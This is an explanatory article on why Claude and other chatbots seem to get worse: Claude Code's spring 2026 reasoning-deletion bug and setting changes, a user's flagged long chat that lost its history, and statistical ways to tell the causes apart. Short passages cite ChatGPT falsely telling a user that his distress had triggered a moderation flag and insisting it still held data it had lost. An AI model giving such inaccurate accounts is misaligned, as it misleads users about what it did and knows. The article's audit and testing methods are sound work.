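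The most direct outside test of whether a chatbot's performance varies with the time of day used OpenAI's GPT-4o, not Claude. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. They attributed about 20% of the variation in its average score to daily and weekly rhythms and suggested server load as a possible cause. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the analysis tested nearly 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, and found six significant peaks, when chance alone would produce about four. None was at exactly 24 hours, although a daily rhythm that changes over the week could explain that.

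*Agents of Discovery* (2025) offers weak evidence to the contrary. In a test that lasted only five days, GPT-4.1 replied faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it, but its results were about as good as on weekdays.

There is little outside evidence on Claude. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) found Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 fairly stable over two weeks in August 2026. But the tests ran at 2 a.m. Eastern time, so the results don't cover busy hours, and the paper lists Opus 5 as tested only weekly.

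In early 2026, *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, by qwesr123, pointed to a significant drop of about 4% over a month on MarginLab's tracker. The tracker runs all of Claude Code, so a change in Claude Code's software could produce the same drop as a change in the model or its servers.

*Thinking Depth Regression* describes an analysis of Claude Code logs from spring 2026 in which Claude reasoned 8.8 times as much in the hour with the most reasoning as in the hour with the least. The lowest hour was 5 p.m. Pacific time, when American use is heavy. This is the most suggestive evidence that load affects Claude, but comparing the two most extreme hours exaggerates any pattern, and less reasoning doesn't always mean a worse answer.

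*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter audit, which can detect from a few hundred requests that a provider is answering 10% of requests with a different model. The auditor scores the answers using a local copy of the model the provider is supposed to be running. Outsiders can't run this audit on Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

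## The Claude Code fault of spring 2026 that erased earlier reasoning

For two weeks in spring 2026, Claude Code deleted the model's record of its own reasoning at every turn in some sessions, and users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive. The servers worked but received incomplete text, unlike in the 2025 faults, when they mishandled the right text.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the complaints to this fault and two other changes: a lower default for how much Claude reasons and an instruction to write less. The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents.

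### Why Claude's reasoning stays in the history

To complete a single task, a coding assistant may reason, open a file, reason again, edit the file and run a test, and repeat this many times. The edits and test results show what it did, but often only the reasoning shows why, including which options it rejected. Claude Code therefore normally sends the earlier reasoning back to the model with every request.

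For subscribers, the prompt cache expires after an hour without activity, so the first message after a longer break makes the service process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which one message in a 900,000-token conversation uses a significant share of the user's allowance. Cherny wrote that the team had also tried removing old messages and tool output, but that removing old reasoning worked best.

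On 26 March, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that was meant to drop old reasoning once, from the next request after a session had been idle for over an hour. It would then go back to keeping reasoning. The cache would already have expired, so changing the history would not waste any cached work, and the service would have fewer tokens to process. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead cleared the reasoning at every turn until the user closed the program.

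### Five turns with the fault

Suppose a programmer is using Claude to repair an online shop and takes a long lunch after the second message.

| Turn | User's message | Claude's reasoning | Earlier reasoning it should have read | Earlier reasoning it did read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why do some customers pay twice? | The shop resends slow payments | None yet | None yet |
| 2 | Fix it | Give each payment an ID, so the bank can spot repeats | Turn 1 | Turn 1 |
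| 3 (after lunch) | Do refunds have the same problem? | Yes, but the bank rejects payment IDs for refunds, so they need their own | None (cleared once, as planned) | None |
| 4 | Fix that and add a test | The bank's live server would move real money, so use a fake one | Turn 3 | None |
| 5 | The test fails | – | Turns 3 and 4 | None |

Anthropic's *Context editing* explains why turns 4 and 5 start with no earlier reasoning. Claude Code used a setting that keeps the reasoning from only one turn, and the turn in progress counts as that turn. Each new user message therefore cleared the reasoning from all earlier turns. Claude could still read its reasoning since the latest message, but a follow-up sent while it was working started a new turn and erased that reasoning too.

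At turn 5, Claude can still read every message, edit and test result. But it has lost the reason refunds have separate IDs, so it might replace them with payment IDs or investigate the bank's rules again. It might also run the test on the live server. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, which Anthropic attributed to the missing reasoning. The damage presumably depended on how much Claude had explained in its visible replies, which stayed in the history.

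Anthropic did not publish a measurement of how much the deletion lowered quality. Salle and colleagues' finding that Opus 4.6 performed adequately without its old reasoning is a poor guide to the fault's effect, because they removed the reasoning only before a summary, which is much milder than removing it at every turn.

The fault also broke the cache, so a change meant to reduce the processing needed to return to an old session increased it for every later turn. Once Claude Code removed the previous turn's reasoning, nothing after that point matched the earlier request, and the service couldn't reuse its stored computation. If turn 4 had loaded 40,000 tokens of files and test output, the service had to process them again at turn 5. Anthropic believes this is why some users' allowances ran out faster than expected.

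### A lower setting and a word limit

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users were waiting so long for a reply that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in the program and in a release note that called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" (reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*). Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default.

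Anthropic says it reversed this change on 7 April, but its *Changelog* (2026) limits that day's update to Team and Enterprise customers and people using an API key or another company's cloud. Pro and Max subscribers got high effort back in the week of 20–24 April, according to Anthropic's release notes, and on 21 April according to arknill, an independent analyst who compared Anthropic's report with the changelog. Max subscribers who left the setting alone therefore had medium effort for 48 days, two weeks longer than the report suggests.

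Anthropic introduced the word limit with Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April. The new model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling it to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April. Models can use the text between tool calls to work out their next step, which may be why shortening it lowered performance.

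| Change | Dates | Models | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April (21 April for Pro and Max) | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less reasoning before acting |
| Repeated deletion | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | No reasoning from earlier turns |
| Word limit | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less text between actions; 3% drop on one test |

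A Max subscriber who kept the default settings and took long breaks might have found Claude careless in early March, forgetful by the end of the month and curt in mid-April. A user who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Anyone reading both users' accounts would think Claude was getting worse in a general but inconsistent way, which is how Anthropic says the combined effect looked.

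It is uncertain how much worse Claude Code got. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3%, which covers only the word limit. The article also doesn't explain how Kennedy's team combined defects, security problems and completed tasks into one number.

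### How the fault passed the tests

The code that deleted the reasoning went through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and the code did nothing unplanned until the user had returned and taken at least one more turn. Benchmark tasks normally run without a break, so they would not trigger it. MarginLab's daily tracker probably missed it for the same reason.

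Such idle sessions were routine for some users, though Anthropic called them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, said he had 11 of them open at the time and estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in recently started ones.

Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One tested message queuing on Anthropic's servers, only for its staff. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. If the display change had the same effect for customers, many of them may have escaped the fault, but Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions affected.

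Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, it ran its automatic reviewer on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised. The company promised to have more staff use the public version, test every change to the system prompt on each model, and release risky changes gradually.

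### From complaints to a cause

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. According to InfoQ, Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it straight away.

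Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied in early April, while the fault was still active. Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's reasoning by default, so saved transcripts no longer contained it, and Cherny suggested that the analysis had mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This objection doesn't apply to the tool call counts, because the transcripts still recorded those calls. Cherny also pointed to the lower default effort and to a February change that let Opus 4.6 decide how long to reason. When another user wrote that Claude rushed to finish even at high effort, Cherny asked for a feedback ID so that the team could check whether this was a fault or normal variation.

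Anthropic found the causes with the help of users, and it credited those who had used Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. But the three changes don't explain the whole decline. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Laurenzo dated it from February, and the earliest of the three changes came on 4 March. The February change to Opus 4.6 is a possible cause, but Anthropic's report doesn't discuss it.

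Anthropic also said it had quickly confirmed that the API (its programming interface) and the servers running the model were unaffected. A programmer who sent the API a full Claude Code conversation, with all its reasoning and effort set to high, should therefore have got better answers than Claude Code was giving at the time, and that difference would have pointed to the product layer. In 2025, when the servers were at fault, both Claude Code and the API could have given bad answers.

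A short question would not have revealed the deletion in this comparison, because a new conversation has no earlier reasoning to lose. Copying Claude Code's requests exactly would have hidden all three causes. A programmer can set the effort level, the clearing of reasoning and the system prompt through the API, so both sides of the comparison would have had the same settings.

### Whether these were faults or decisions

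Critics objected that Anthropic had presented all three changes as the same kind of problem. The lower effort and the word limit were deliberate decisions that Anthropic had tested before release, and only the repeated deletion was a bug. The distinction matters because better testing can catch a bug, but users can object to a decision only if they know about it.

Anthropic had announced the lower effort, which users could reverse with one command, but not the word limit. arknill found that the changelog mentioned neither the limit nor the deletion of reasoning, either when Anthropic introduced them or when it removed them, though the entry for 10 April lists dozens of other fixes. Even the deletion Anthropic had planned would have been a hidden intervention, because Anthropic would have removed part of a running conversation without telling the user.

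Some users argued that Claude Code should have shown them the cost of returning to an old session and let them choose whether to drop the reasoning. From 4 April, the program already did part of this for Pro subscribers who returned after a long break, by showing them roughly how many tokens their next message would send uncached.

Others suspected that Anthropic wanted to save computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Lower effort and a shorter history both reduce the work its servers do, so a wish to save computing power may have influenced the decisions to make those changes. But it can't explain the bug, which made the servers process more text.

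Claude Code still shortens some conversations after a break, but users now have more control. Since late April, it has offered to summarise large old sessions when a user resumes them. According to Anthropic's current guide, it can also compact a long conversation while the user is away, unless they turn this off.

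## A six-thousand-message story that lost its past

Anthropic eventually explained the faults in Claude Code, but most users who notice something wrong never hear from the company. In *The locked chat*, published on 16 October 2026, the user EshAlora reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had suddenly forgotten recent events in a thriller that EshAlora had been playing with Claude models in a single chat since 5 August. EshAlora tried to work out the cause from their own records.

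The chat has more than 6,000 messages, in which the user's character is held captive, escapes and gets caught again. No context window holds that much, so the app has compacted the chat at least six times. After the compaction early on 29 September, Opus 5.5 continued the scene but had lost track of what happened a few scenes before, and it guessed one event incorrectly. It replied to EshAlora that it had only a brief summary and its own note files, then failed twice to look up the older text. EshAlora then retold the important events and the model wrote them down.

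| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 August | Three compactions | Data export |
| 21 September, 7:23 p.m. | Latest version of the chat that Claude's search can find | Models' reports |
| 21 September, 7:38 p.m. | A safety filter stops a reply for the first time | Data export, screenshot |
| 21–24 September | The filter stops five more replies | Data export |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5 takes over from Opus 5 | EshAlora's account |
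| By 23 September | Fourth compaction | Data export |
| 26 September | A new version of the app appears | EshAlora's account |
| 29 September, 3:53 a.m. | Fifth compaction; the saved transcript starts here | File listing in the export |
| 30 September, about 1 p.m. | Sixth compaction; the transcript starts here instead | Model's report |

### Two routes to the old text

In the app, Claude has a workspace, a temporary computer where it can run tools and read files. After each of the first four compactions, the software added a note telling the model that "the full uncompacted conversation is stored in a transcript file". Those compactions removed even the latest messages from the model's input, so Claude depended on this file for anything the summary omitted.

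Another user had found the same arrangement in March. *Claude Desktop saves full uncompacted conversations to /mnt/transcripts/* (gugosf114, 2026) describes a long chat that had been compacted a few times. The user asked Claude for some earlier passages, expecting fragments, and Claude returned them in full from a 9,124-line file that held the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning. The user had not known the file existed and found no mention of it in Anthropic's documentation.

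On 29 September, EshAlora's transcript file started at 3:53 a.m., the time of the compaction. It contained nothing from August and none of the scenes since the fourth compaction, which the model had presumably been reading until that night. According to the model, the same thing happened after the next compaction.

The second route was a tool that reads past chats. Anthropic says it searches for relevant passages, appears in the chat as a tool call and, when used in a project, searches only that project. Opus 5.5 first reported that the tool had returned only "content redacted". The next day it tried twice more, once asking for the current chat and once using the chat's identifier, and quoted the full message: "Content redacted, chat flagged by safety classifier". Claude Fable 5 reported the same message when EshAlora had it try to read the thriller from a different chat.

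Dark fiction alone doesn't seem to block the tool. Opus 5.5 easily read another chat in the project that was more than a thousand turns long and, in EshAlora's view, just as harsh. Anthropic does exclude some chats on purpose. A July 2026 version of its help page lists chats in which Claude has used the customer's linked accounts in Personal Finance.

If there was a flag, it may have been in place for eight days before it did noticeable harm. Until the compaction on 29 September, the model could read the recent story in its ordinary input. It needed the tool only after that text was gone and the transcript file had also failed. A user could hardly be expected to connect the forgetting with a filter that had stopped a few replies the week before.

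### What may have set off the flag

EshAlora had given the model a set of short rules, called anchors, to read before every turn. On 21 September they stepped out of the story to ask why Claude now kept producing a thinking block (the app's display of its reasoning) and no anchors. The filter stopped the reply, which it had not done before. According to a notice in the app, the model's safeguards had flagged the message as "reasoning_extraction", though this sometimes happens with "safe, normal conversations". EshAlora could edit the message or continue with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The filter blocked the same question again but let through a version that asked only about the anchors.

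This was almost certainly a false alarm. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning, and according to its help page on the Fable models, it stops such requests outright instead of passing them to another model. EshAlora mentioned the reasoning but didn't ask to see it.

The other four stops came during the story, three of them while the character was planning an escape. Opus 5.5 had taken over by then, on the day of its release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model came with the safeguards developed for the company's most capable models. In the cybersecurity section of the model's system card, Anthropic adds that it had temporarily widened its safety margin while it worked to reduce false alarms. Stricter filters might explain why a story that had been dark since August was stopped that week, though the same model then continued it for days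 without another stop.

EshAlora suspects that the first stop flagged the chat, because every search result was timestamped 15 minutes before it. Two later story messages were missing from the results, as was everything from the following eight days. The strength of this evidence depends on how often Anthropic updates the copy of a chat that Claude searches. The first stop is the best candidate if updates happen every few minutes, but any of the six stops could fit if they happen every few days. Measuring how long a new message takes to become searchable in an unflagged chat would help narrow this down.

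### How strong the evidence is

The data export is the best evidence. Users can download it from Claude's website, and it contains details the app doesn't display, such as the reason each reply ended and the notes the software gave the model. Anthropic's systems recorded these details before anyone had a theory about them. The export supports the six stops, the four notes about a full transcript, and the short transcript of 29 September, which appears in a file listing made by one of the model's tools.

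Log entries can still be misleading. claudehowto (2026), in *`Compacted while idle, before the prompt cache expired` が出たときにまず見ること*, summarises complaints that Claude Code compacted idle sessions automatically and logged them as "manual" compactions. This is a second-hand account of a different product, but it is a reason to check what a log label means before relying on it.

The screenshot confirms the wording of the first warning. It also supports EshAlora's complaint that the app never told them about a flag on the chat, since the window refers to a single message.

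The central claim, that a safety classifier had flagged the whole chat, has the weakest support. EshAlora doesn't have the tool's raw output, only what two models wrote about it, and models sometimes invent such things. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT falsely assured a user that his distress had triggered an internal moderation flag.

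EshAlora's evidence is better than that because two models in separate chats gave identical wording. Fable 5 also reported that the thriller had last changed that afternoon, which it could hardly have known without access to some record of the chat. The identical wording would be weaker evidence if EshAlora's request, or notes shared within the project, already contained the message.

This is a single case, and the user has a stake in it. EshAlora runs *Long-term behavioral studies of language models*, a website of articles and home-made tests about long fiction with chatbots. The site carries a notice that it is written with a language model. The case is valuable because EshAlora, unlike most people who complain about a forgetful chatbot, kept the records and separates what they contain from what the models said.

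### One healthy chat for comparison

An unflagged chat in the same project went through a compaction on 28 September. Its transcript reached back to its first message, three days earlier. The flag is an obvious difference between the two chats, but the app had also changed.

On 16 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it was merging its chat app with Cowork, its product for longer tasks. Customers got the new version at different times, even on the same plan (Vonk, 2026, *Cowork and chat become one Claude*), so its arrival in EshAlora's app on 26 September is unremarkable. According to Willison, the chat app's workspaces had used gVisor, which isolates programs from the rest of a server, while Cowork's had used a complete virtual computer. Moving thousands of old chats from one system to the other could easily go wrong for some of them.

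File paths in the export suggest that the thriller's transcripts were saved the old way until the merger. The healthy chat began a day before the new app appeared but was first compacted afterwards, so it had no old transcript to move. The thriller differed from the healthy chat in two ways, because it had been flagged and it also had a history of compactions in the old app. EshAlora recognises that this one comparison can't separate the two explanations.

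Two other kinds of chat could. One is an unflagged chat that was compacted in both the old app and the new one. The other is a flagged chat that began in the new app. The explanations predict different results for them:

| Why the transcript was cut short | Unflagged chat from the old app | Flagged chat from the new app |
|---|---|---|
| The flag restarts the workspace | Keeps its text | Loses it |
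| The merged app mishandles older chats | Loses it | Keeps it |
| Only a flag and an older chat together do this | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| The chat is too long | Loses it only if very long | Loses it only if very long |
| The workspace fails at random | Loses it sometimes | Loses it sometimes |

The first kind is easy to find. Anyone with a long, harmless chat from the summer could ask Claude, after the next compaction, to list the transcript file and give the time of its first entry. The second kind is harder to find because deliberately triggering a safety filter could put a user's account at risk, but people whose chats were flagged by mistake could check those chats.

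The fourth compaction came after the first filter stop, and the model still received the usual note about a full transcript. If that stop flagged the chat, the flag didn't immediately end the arrangement. This is only weak evidence against the flag as an explanation, because the note may be standard text and the export doesn't show how far back the file went at the time.

The loss on 30 September is evidence against a single accident during the merger. The app had been in its new form for four days by then, and the lost text had been written since the previous morning, so it had never been in the old system. If the merger was responsible, it must have left the chat in a state where every compaction started a new session. The loss also makes length a less likely cause, since the file only had to hold about 33 hours of the story, unless the software was trying to rebuild the entire chat each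 time. But the evidence for this second loss is the model's own report.

The difference between the two chats could be due to chance. If the workspace failed at half of all compactions, two failures in the thriller and none in the other chat would occur one time in eight. rulestack's *What survives /compact in Claude Code* shows why repeated tests matter. Claude Code restored the user's main instruction file after all eight compactions, but after two of them it lost a skill, which is a set of instructions for a particular kind of task. Someone who had tested only one compaction would most likely have found nothing wrong.

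A known outage on 29 September can't be the cause. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) warned that some messages might not have been saved, but only those sent between 14:00 and 14:59 UTC, hours after the compaction. Compaction had failed before. Anthropic switched it off for about five hours on 5 February while fixing a problem, according to IsDown's *Conversation compaction temporarily disabled on claude.ai* (2026).

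The two routes may well have failed for different reasons. If the models quoted the message correctly, the flag explains why the tool refused to read the chat. The merged app seems a somewhat more likely cause of the missing transcript than the flag, because the trouble appeared three days after the app arrived and the note on 23 September was still normal. Anthropic could settle both questions from its logs, but it doesn't appear to have replied publicly. No other user seems to have posted the same "content redacted" message.

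### Flags on whole conversations elsewhere

In a partly similar case, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that security researchers using Claude could not continue some sessions because of material earlier in the conversation. Even a simple follow-up failed, and they had to start again. Those users saw an error immediately, whereas EshAlora could continue the story and discovered the problem only when a reply depended on the old text.

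A flag can also limit what users can do with a chat. OpenAI says it may prevent people from sharing a ChatGPT conversation that contains a problematic message. ISMS Copilot, an assistant for information-security work, won't let users delete a conversation with a flagged message. It shows a notice when they try and explains the reason in its help pages.

If a filter has stopped something dangerous in a chat, a user shouldn't be able to recover the surrounding material by opening a new chat and asking Claude to read the old one. That reason for withholding a flagged chat from the model is much weaker inside the flagged chat itself, where Anthropic let the same model keep reading and writing the story for more than a week. Blocking the tool there did little to contain the material, and it left the model to guess at the plot. If the message was genuine, the block was also a hidden intervention,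 because the software withheld the conversation and gave the reason to the model but not to the user.

Products also lose history when no safety filter is involved. *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a user of the coding tool Antigravity who returned to a long session and found a notice that the server had "cleared a prefix of the conversation". The readable history and the work in progress had vanished from the screen. Brinsa's *ChatGPT Lost the Data and Kept the User* retells how Paul Hebert spent three hours organising legal documents with ChatGPT and got back a chart with three rows. The chatbot insisted that it still had the rest. Opus 5.5 did better in the thriller. Apart from its one wrong guess, it admitted that it could not see the earlier scenes, which gave EshAlora a reason to check the export.

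## How to tell the causes apart from outside

EshAlora had a data export and a second chat to compare with the one that failed. Most users have only what is on the screen, where several causes look alike. They learn more by repeating the failed request in a new chat, or by sending the whole transcript to the same model through the API.

### What each cause predicts

The table applies when only one cause is acting. "Appears through the API" means that the problem also occurs when a programmer sends the complete visible conversation straight to the model.

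| Cause | What changes | Onset | Depends on topic | Persists in a new chat | Appears through the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses a long input badly | Facts | Gradual | Little | No | Yes |
| Drift | Voice | Early, then steady | Yes | No | Yes |
| Product cuts or summarises old text | Facts | Sudden | No | No | No |
| Reminder triggered by length | Voice | Sudden | No | No | No |
| Reminder triggered by topic † | Voice | Sudden | Yes | If the topic comes up | No |
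| Switch of model triggered by topic † | Voice | Sudden | Yes | If the topic comes up | No |
| New default for every chat | Voice or care | Sudden | No | Yes | No |
| Server fault | Either | Sudden | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The two causes marked † have the same predictions in every column, so to tell them apart a user needs a label with the model's name, or hidden data like the browser fields that Lex found in ChatGPT. Cutting text from the input and using a long input badly differ only in onset and in the API column, and onset is hard to judge from memory. Suppose a model gets 10% of old details wrong, and a writer refers back to one old detail a day. The first mistake will come after about ten days, on average, and will look like a sudden failure even though the model was just as unreliable before.

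A new chat is most useful as a test when the problem persists there, because that rules out causes that depend on the old conversation. If the problem goes away, the user has learned little, because starting again removes the long history, any summary of it and any reminder triggered by length together, and may also move the user off a faulty server.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

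A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently even when nothing about the service has changed, so any test has to allow for ordinary variation. Most of this variation comes from deliberate randomness in choosing tokens, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero the software should always choose the most likely token, but the answers still vary a little.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips that run language models keep more digits but have the same problem. The order in which they add can depend on how many requests they process together, which varies with traffic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes research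 in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced most of the variation to this. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that this affects nearly all services that run language models.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit matters when two tokens have almost the same score, because it can change which one ranks first. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several kinds of chip. Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. A model that gives the name "Ana" a 99% probability will therefore keep writing it. If a coat and a kitchen drawer are about equally likely, the model may choose differently each time, and the rest of the scene will follow from that choice.

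Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how much this affects the accuracy of short answers. They asked seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions five times each, always in a fresh chat. Two attempts at a question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app, so about one repeat in twenty in the app changed from right to wrong or back for no visible reason.

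### Planting facts at known positions

A tester can plant facts throughout a conversation to find out which parts the model can still use. In a 200-turn story, for example, every fifth turn could mention one detail, such as a ferry's name or a locker number, making 40 in all. The details have to be impossible to guess. The tester should ask about each fact in a separate copy of the chat, as Ding and colleagues did.

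The pattern of failures is more informative than their number. Suppose the chatbot gets 24 facts right and 16 wrong. If the 16 failures are exactly the 16 oldest facts, the product has probably removed the start of the conversation. If the failures were randomly distributed, the chance of that pattern would be about one in 63 billion. A model that receives the whole conversation may also do worse on older facts, but it is unlikely to get every fact wrong before a certain turn and every fact right after it. Failures scattered through the conversation suggest that the model is at fault, especially if it answers with one of the other planted details.

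A summary leaves a less tidy pattern because it keeps what seems important and drops the rest. The tester should plant some facts that matter to the plot and some that don't. If the chatbot loses only the incidental facts, and only those planted before a certain turn, a summary is the likely cause.

Wrong answers can also help identify the cause. If ten copies of the chat put the missing key in six different places, the model is probably guessing. If all ten give the same wrong birth year, a summary or saved memory may contain it. This is only a hint, since models also make some guesses more often than others.

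The test has several limits. A search tool or a saved memory can bring back a fact that is no longer in the history, so the tester should turn these off where possible. Some apps offer no way to copy a chat. A new test story may miss a fault that affected only the original conversation. To check for such a fault, the user can take 40 details from the old transcript and note their positions, but should choose them before seeing which ones the chatbot gets wrong.

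### Replaying the conversation through the API

A programmer can send the transcript of a failed chat to the API and compare its answer with the app's. If the API repeatedly gets Ana's name right while the app keeps calling her Maria, the model can evidently handle the conversation, and the cause is probably in the product layer or a server.

However, the API and the app can differ without any known fault. In Wang, Baumann and colleagues' tests, API answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than app answers. The researchers turned off memory and, where they could, web search, and sent each question to the API and the app within seconds of each other. All seven systems did better through the API, by between 1.9 and 4.6 points, although the app scored higher on some tests.

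The widest gap between the API and the app was in a test of flattery. Each item described a personal dispute in two versions with the blame reversed, and the researchers counted how often the model took the writer's side in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided doing so in 72.6% of cases through the API but only 44.2% in the app. A user who tried both might conclude that somebody had tampered with the app that day, even though the difference had been there all along.

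Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the app with system prompts that had circulated online. The API's answers became about as inconsistent as the app's, but the average gap in accuracy hardly changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures ignore which side did better, so they are larger than 3.4.) The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight trials. All these tests used single questions in empty chats, so the normal gap in a long conversation could be larger or smaller.

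In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested longer exchanges, using 56 conversations of 20 turns in which a model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Half ran through the API and half in ChatGPT, where research assistants copied the messages across by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging delusions, through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction.

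Safety routing might explain part of the GPT-4o result. The API tests took place in early October 2025, just after OpenAI began sending sensitive chats to another model, and the test conversations were highly sensitive. Kirgis and colleagues point out that researchers can't test the router automatically on a large scale. Conversations that started alike could also soon differ, because the simulated user responded to each answer.

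Both sides of a comparison also have to run at about the same time. In August 2025, GPT-5's API version showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in the same scenarios. By October the ratio had reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same.

A chatbot's tone can also differ in either direction between the app and the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave personality questionnaires to seven models and found less hostility through the API than in the apps. The researchers were surprised, because they thought the apps might have stronger safety restrictions.

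### How large a difference has to be

Suppose a tester sends the 200-turn story through the API and gets 36 of the 40 planted facts right, while the app gets 24 right. A standard way to judge the difference is to divide it by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions, and p is the success rate across all questions. The rates are 0.9 and 0.6, and p is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Dividing the difference of 0.3 by 0.097 gives a z of about 3.1. If the two services were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about once in 500 tests.

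With only ten questions on each side, 9 right against 6 right gives the same two rates, but z is only about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight, or nearly one time in three by an exact calculation, which is more reliable for such small numbers. This result is too weak to show whether the difference is real, but many complaints about a chatbot rest on about this much evidence.

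The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Forty facts from one chat don't quite meet that condition, because a single bad summary can remove 16 of them at once. The result would be good evidence that something went wrong in this chat, but weak evidence about how often the app fails. To estimate how often it fails, the tester needs several chats, each with its own planted facts.

Even a reliable difference could have several causes. The app might have cut the first 80 turns, used less reasoning or switched to a weaker model, and any of these could produce a result of 24 out of 40. Wang, Baumann and colleagues list nine stages between a question and the displayed answer. They could hold some constant, such as the wording of the question, and vary others, such as the system prompt, but they could not see which exact version of the model was running or how the servers handled a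 request.

A tester can narrow down the causes by changing one thing at a time in the API version. If the tester deletes the first 80 turns and the API then misses the same 16 facts as the app, missing text explains the app's errors much better than a weaker model does. A change of voice is harder to trace this way, because either a reminder or a different model could make the replies less warm.

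### Checking which model is answering

Researchers have developed statistical tests of whether a service runs the model it names. The tests are mostly meant to check third-party companies, which can save money by running a cheaper model or a compressed copy of the named one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of a model and from the service under test. They compared pairs of answers position by position and counted the matches. The distance between the two sources is:

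distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

If answers from the same source match at 30% of positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 20%, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2. The distance between two identical services would be close to zero. In summer 2024, the test showed that 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own release.

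When asked to pick a number, letter or colour, each language model picks some options more often than others. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this pattern in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* to test whether a relay was serving the real model. They sent five such prompts 50 times each and compared the choices with 1,000 stored answers to each prompt from the real model. One check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

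Mei and colleagues' test, which needs a local copy of the model, was designed for services that replace only some of the answers. The results of the three tests are not directly comparable, because they looked for different kinds of substitution:

| Test | Requests | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 | 77% for altered copies of a model (median) | 5% by design |
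| Miao and colleagues | 250 | Over 99% of verdicts correct for four models | 5% by design |
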